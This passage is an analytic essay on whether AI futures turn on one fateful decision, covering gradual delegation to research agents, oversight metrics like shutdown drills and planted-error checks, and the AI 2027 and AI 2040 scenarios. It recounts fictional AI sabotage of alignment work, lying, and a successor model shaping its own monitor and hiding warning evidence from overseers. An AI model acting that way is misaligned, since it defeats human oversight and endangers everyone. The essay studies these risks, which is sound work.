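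The researchers formally set the goals throughout. From January 2029, though, they choose from a list that the agents have ranked, and if they nearly always pick the top project, it is hard to say whether they or the agents are choosing. Suppose also that two of the original ten researchers leave each year, their replacements have never run an experiment by hand, and the team needs five people who can in order to work without agents. The team could then carry on without agents until July 2029.

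An approval log would not reveal any of this. Every change would carry a researcher's name in 2029, just as it did in 2027. The share of changes that researchers reject would be little better, since it falls both when agents make fewer mistakes and when people stop looking for them. The team would learn more by keeping four other records:

- For goals, how often the researchers start a project that was not on the agents' list.
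- For checking, how many of 20 deliberately planted errors the reviewers find each month.
- For stopping, the result of a regular, unannounced shutdown drill, including how long it took.
- For doing without, how long the team takes to repeat a recent result with the agents switched off.

If reviewers found 17 of the planted errors in early 2027 and four in late 2028, the manager would know that checking had lapsed, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. The drills take time, so a team in a hurry would be tempted to drop them, and a gap in the records would also be a warning.

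### Will anybody have to choose?

Some people expect an explicit decision. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. An interview with him published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discusses the choice an American president might then face, in 2028 or 2029, between racing on and making a deal with China. There are practical reasons to expect such a moment. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that somebody has to allocate it, and OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. It also admits that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

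The opposite view is that the choice will be split into many small delegations like the invented team's, much as people might lose influence across society without any one event. Anthropic's account of how AI advances supports this view, since it holds that great new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In that case the successor is the sum of thousands of fixes, more of them made by agents each year, and no one designs it as a whole. Even Kokotajlo expects a deal with China to look more like the constant staff contacts between the Allies in the Second World War than like one signed treaty.

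Governments could create a decision point where none would arise naturally. The think tank IFP proposes that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers or to making automated research safer.

It is hard to decide when someone has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy sets one at "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the November review, read the review as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. But the policy also refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above two. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. A threshold for full automation would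 be easier to recognise, but it might come too late. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

A formal decision therefore seems likely, if only because the computing power is expensive, but it may have little effect. Suppose the director of the invented team had asked in September 2027 whether agents should design the next model. The researchers could have read all the evidence before answering, and done the work themselves if they said no. If the director asked two years later, they would have read less than 2% of the evidence, and fewer than half could do the work by hand.

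The team could keep the decision meaningful by never letting its agents produce more than people can read. The limit would not reduce the team's output until September 2027. By September 2029 the team would be producing a sixty-fourth as much as a rival without the limit. How far behind this put the team would depend on the quality of the rival's unread work.

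## Can a story with one fateful choice fit gradual growth?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI does most of its research. The story splits into two endings at a single vote, where the voters face the same choice as the director of the invented team, with a rival close behind. In the same group's AI 2040 scenario, published in July 2026, the outcome depends instead on a deal between the American and Chinese governments.

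### Two votes of 6 to 4

By September 2027 in the first story, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any person. It also runs the company's cybersecurity. Researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been secretly sabotaging the work. Tools for inspecting the model's internals also raise alarms, but these are often false. The safety team wants to go back to the older Agent-3. The managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is two months behind.

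A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. In October the committee hears both sides and votes 6–4, in one ending to keep using Agent-4 and in the other to slow down and reassess. Two members switching their votes is enough to change the result.

In the first ending, OpenBrain applies a few quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own interests, officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the second ending, outside researchers help catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read. A few humans stay in charge. A summary by the AI Futures Project describes a superintelligence loyal to senior OpenBrain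 and government officials, which gives them "power over the fate of humanity".

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the first ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular result. They added the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The AI Futures Project notes that the hopeful ending was harder to write, since it had to reach a good result from a difficult starting point. The October 2027 branch therefore marks a point where the authors could still see a path to a good outcome, which doesn't imply that this month would matter more than any other.

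The growth leading up to the vote needs no sudden jump. AI 2027 bases its forecast for 2025 and 2026 largely on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and expects AI's help with research to speed things up after that. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. By October 2027, Agent-4 can make them improve 70 times as fast. At a steady rate of growth, that multiplier would have doubled about every three and a half months.

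### A slow pace that two governments choose

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project calls its second scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction." Superintelligence arrives in 2040 if the United States and China make a deal, but would arrive in 2030 without one. The fateful choice to make a deal is what makes the growth gradual.

Astral Codex Ten explains that the group's proposal, Plan A, assumes American leaders make only good decisions while everyone else behaves as usual, which includes trying to thwart America when it suits them. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo described how the story reaches its main choice. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over a flowchart of policies. They first have to say whether they would let American AI improve itself faster than China's can, or make a deal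 so that neither country has to race. The unidentified winner then carries out the policy they argued for.

The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out how the deal begins, and Astral Codex Ten describes most of what follows:

1. Each country declares its computing power, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models.
2. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
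3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling, which both governments raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the most brilliant people. These systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.
5. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons. People still make everyday policy, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

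Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo on the four principles behind the plan, which are that governments should buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible. He expects the first two to bring about the third, because companies and countries that can read the leaders' research will catch up. The fourth principle is why he wants data centres that a rival could destroy, but it conflicts with the second because sharing research can't be undone.

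The authors also limit how slow the plan can be, because arms agreements tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, while the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also hide about 1.5% of its chips, which the authors think would take more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage. Cheaper chips would eventually make secret projects easier for everybody. The plan therefore replaces a deadline around 2030 with a vaguer one about ten or twenty years later. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the plan lets the pause continue, but the deal could still collapse.

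The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo gives a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together, these estimates imply only about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports somewhat lower odds from the individual authors, 3–15%, perhaps because they were judging only Plan A itself. He also reports that they give the deal a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the 15% and the 48% are both right, then in at least 33% of the worlds that adopt the plan, the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired without a total catastrophe.

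### Three tests for a turning point

Authors can make almost any choice look fateful by giving it a dramatic scene. Three questions help to check whether the ending really depends on it:

- Would the opposite choice have changed the ending?
- Would the same choice have come too late if people had made it six months later?
- Had earlier choices already settled the ending?

| Choice | Would the opposite choice change the ending? | Would six months' delay be too late? | Had earlier choices settled it? |
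|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: the committee votes to slow down in October 2027 | Yes, if several later decisions also go well | Yes, unless AI improves much more slowly than the authors expect | Partly, because Agent-4 already runs much of the company |
| *AI 2040*: a president seeks a deal with China around 2029 | Yes, it moves superintelligence from 2040 to 2030 | Perhaps, depending on how quickly training can stop | Partly, because inspectors need equipment that takes years to prepare |
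| *Advanced AI Possible Futures*: AI stalls, and two versions of 2029 follow | Nobody chooses between the two versions | Probably not, because AI is improving slowly | Largely, by how people built and spread AI before 2029 |

The vote in *AI 2027* passes the first test less clearly than the plot suggests, because the hopeful ending needs at least five more things to go right. OpenBrain has to shut down Agent-4 once its lies come out. It has to accept a replacement, Safer-1, that speeds up research only 20 times instead of 70. The president has to merge OpenBrain with its American competitors to keep ahead of China. Committee members who daydream about seizing power have to hold back. Finally, in April 2028, the company lets a superintelligence design its successors. The researchers know they cannot correct a mistake at this point, so this step is the story's first critical try.

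If each of these had an 80% chance of going well, a vote to slow down would lead to the hopeful ending only about a third of the time. The committee's vote would still matter a great deal if the alternative were near-certain disaster, but a failure at any of the later steps would matter just as much.

The answer to the second question depends on speed. In the bad ending, the authors write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, so a vote to slow down in April 2028 would come about four months too late. But they also think AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower during 2027 than they describe. If the ten weeks between the vote and the end of December changed by the same factor, the committee would have almost a year to change its mind at the slowest speed and two weeks at the fastest, though AI could improve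 smoothly in both cases.

On the third question, some of the blame falls on people who never sat on the committee. OpenBrain had trusted Agent-3 with too much of the safety research and then let Agent-4 guard its computers. It also trained Agent-4 in a way that made the model's reasoning unreadable. These choices made it harder, but not impossible, for the committee to slow down. The committee existed only because a whistleblower leaked a memo, so the decision to leak it is almost as plausible a turning point as the vote.

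Plan A easily passes the first test within its own story, because the deal delays superintelligence by ten years. The second test is harder to pass. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. A president who took office in January 2029 and asked for it immediately might not have it until January 2031, after superintelligence would have arrived without a deal. The plan relies on a temporary halt to training until the equipment is ready, and starting that halt six months late could be fatal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he considers 2030 a fairly late date for superintelligence, although it is the median estimate of his co-author Thomas Larsen. If superintelligence comes as early as Kokotajlo expects, the president might already be too late on the first day in office.

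He also partly answered the third question. He regrets that hardly anything important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. He expects this to be easier politically, and thinks China would be more likely to join a scheme that already worked in America. Rodriguez and Cox also report his argument that Chinese companies largely build on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. Congress would then make an important choice before the president did, and the president's choice would be a smaller step.

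*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, instead offers five separate scenarios, so no single decision divides the good futures from the bad. In "Plateau", AI runs short of new data and stops improving much, and people turn to smaller, cheaper models that run on their own machines. The scenario then has two versions of 2029. In "A Bright Winter", this slower and more widely spread AI makes society more resilient. The other version is called "Decentralised Mayhem".

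The two versions of "Plateau" describe how the same technology might work out, and no particular person chooses between them. The story's premise that AI stalls has looked wrong so far, because AI has kept improving in 2026 at about the same rate as in the previous two years. If AI did stall later, people would have time to correct many of their mistakes, so a plot about one fateful month would make little sense.

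### How one choice could remove the others

The strongest reason to take the single vote seriously is that a few people might hold that much power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain controls a fifth of the world's computing power for AI before the vote, and half after the merger in the hopeful ending. Ten people decide how the company uses it. The blog Planned Obsolescence warns that a small lead can quickly become overwhelming if AI's abilities grow steeply enough. Kokotajlo's earlier work makes this less certain, since he found that a lead measured in time tends to shrink when everyone speeds up.

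Those ten people also have very little time. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do research at 60 times human speed, so each copy does ten years of work in two months. If the committee met once a month, it would meet too rarely, making only one decision for every five years of each copy's work. But the members would have no reason to feel a sudden change, because each month's models would be only somewhat better than the last month's.

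A bad choice can then remove the better options. Once OpenBrain starts using Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, the new model helps design the system that monitors it. It learns which evidence would make the committee stop, and keeps that evidence from appearing. The older models meant to watch it can't follow what it does. Convincing the committee is fairly easy, partly because its members had already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad had happened since.

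People get one more chance in November 2027, when China is desperate for a pause and offers large concessions, and most Americans want to negotiate. The president refuses because America is winning. He could have accepted, and the story might then have ended differently, but the October vote had put him in a position where refusing looked sensible. This resembles Arthur's competing technologies more than a switch flipped once, because each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction easier.

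### What a single vote leaves out

The plot becomes less convincing when several companies are close to the lead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), from the same group, the AI Futures Project, instead puts two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind OpenBrain. That is closer to the situation in 2026, when the leading companies were weeks apart. If OpenBrain's committee voted to slow down in that scenario, it would hold back one of three similar companies, and the others could take the lead within a month. The vote could still decide the outcome if the government then restrained all three, but the government's decision would then matter more.

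Most real decisions are also easier to adjust than the vote appears to be. Even in the story, after the vote to slow down, OpenBrain at first cuts only the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had used to communicate. Researchers then question the copies separately, and the company shuts Agent-4 down after the copies give contradictory answers. If the committee had been wrong about the danger, it could have restored the shared memory and lost a few weeks. OpenAI's managers similarly stopped training twice in 2026 and restarted it each time.

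The committee could go from slowing down to racing at any time, but could go the other way only until about December. A vote to slow down was therefore worth more than its immediate benefits, for the same reason that economists value waiting before an irreversible commitment. Slowing down in October wouldn't have settled the hopeful ending, but it would have kept it possible.

Readers can also follow ten people in a room more easily than thousands of engineers who each delegate a little more to AI. The scenario was meant to be as concrete as possible, and a vote gives it a date, a tally and someone to blame. *Europe 2031*, an AI scenario with a less dramatic premise, describes policymakers whose choices are often reasonable individually, given the trade-offs they face, but together leave Europe badly unprepared. If the world goes wrong that way, a story with one vote will draw attention to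 the wrong people.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim that the split in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the only possible one. They explored many other branches while writing it, and asked readers to write their own from wherever they thought the scenario first went wrong. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, but that such a specific scenario can show only one of many possible futures.

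### Would politicians make the deal?

Critics of Plan A mostly doubt that political leaders will ever face its central choice. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan assumes these leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view by 2028, believing that there is a race to superintelligence and that any policy on AI is therefore also a policy on China. The reader thinks most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. Some politicians already make the connection, since the US and Chinese governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, but a hotline is a much smaller commitment than letting the other country inspect nearly all of your chips.

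The same reader pointed out that the candidates never consider the simplest option, a government takeover of the AI companies. If voters disliked the companies enough, a candidate who promised to seize them might easily beat one who promised a complicated treaty. Something similar happens in the hopeful ending of the group's first scenario, *AI 2027*, where the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to merge OpenBrain with five competitors. If a similar takeover happened in 2028, a single American authority would negotiate with China, and the plan's aim of spreading AI across many companies would be much harder to achieve.

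Friedman, who writes a newsletter, objects to the method as well as the politics. Kokotajlo defends writing scenarios as a way to test policies, because many plans turn out not to work when someone works through them step by step. Friedman replies that a test is of little use if the authors simply assume the political change that the policy needs. The scenario can't show that anyone would sign a deal, but it helps to show what inspectors would have to do once one existed. Writing it also helped its authors find a weakness, when they realised that Congress did too little before the deal.

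Friedman's main argument is about how the two countries would share the benefits. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it American research and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept America ahead would face Salib's objection that China won't accept second place. Friedman also thinks the plan gives each government the other's strengths, with American officials suddenly directing private companies as Chinese officials do, and China becoming as open to independent audits as America.

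He would prefer a series of smaller agreements with limited inspections, concessions that each side can take back, and notice periods before either side withdraws. Replacing one big choice with many small ones suits governments that don't trust each other, but it would take time. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research could be fully automated by the end of 2028, the two governments might still be negotiating the second or third agreement when they needed the last.

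Planned Obsolescence is more sympathetic but also expects something weaker than Plan A. Its author, who works at METR, had just led a study of the risks inside AI companies, where evaluators had to justify in advance every piece of information they wanted to publish. They couldn't ask open questions such as how a company trains its models, and one METR employee couldn't tell his own manager how a test was going for three weeks. If everyone could see all AI research, outsiders could find problems they hadn't thought to ask about and see directly whether a company was breaking a rule.

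But the author calls complete transparency "a very tall order". Companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, and thinks it could still achieve a great deal. This doesn't answer the objection about politicians in 2028 but makes it less damaging, because a president who didn't accept the whole theory of a race to superintelligence might still agree to let auditors into AI companies.

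Plan A acknowledges that its chances are poor. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. Astral Codex Ten expresses the hope that politicians will pick up the plan in a crisis.

### Playing the choice many times

Strategy games let people try the same decision more than once. In games such as *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies and respond to one another's moves. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran tabletop exercises of this kind while working on *AI 2027*. They say the exercises forced them to be more concrete and gave them a much better sense of the strategic options. Their account is evidence that games help people write scenarios, but it is only weak evidence about whether the October vote would decide the outcome.

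A more direct test would start forty games from the same position in October 2027 and tell the committee to slow down in half of them and race in the rest. Suppose players lost control of AI in 16 of the 20 games where they raced and in 8 of the 20 where they slowed down. The vote would clearly matter, but players would still have kept control in four games where they raced and lost it in eight where they slowed down. The organisers could then look at those 12 games for the later choices that changed the result. They could also hold the vote six months later in another twenty games, which would answer the second question in the list of tests.

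Even a good set of results would depend on the game's rules. The designers decide how quickly AI improves and how easily it escapes, and these assumptions largely determine how much a vote can change. Players also know the game is about AI and expect something dramatic before the session ends, whereas real officials might spend the same month dealing with a budget and a war.

You also can't tell from a single scenario how many fateful choices to expect, even if every step in it is the most likely one. Suppose that in each of the next ten quarters there is an independent 15% chance that somebody faces a choice as important as the committee's. The most likely outcome in every quarter is that nobody does, so a scenario built from the most likely steps would contain no such choice. Yet the chance of at least one is about 80%. The chance of exactly one is about 35%, and the chance of two or more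 is about 46%.

To forecast the number of decisive choices, a writer would have to describe many possible futures and give odds for each. Kokotajlo's group has done part of this by publishing odds for Plan A, which it gives at most a one-in-five chance of happening.
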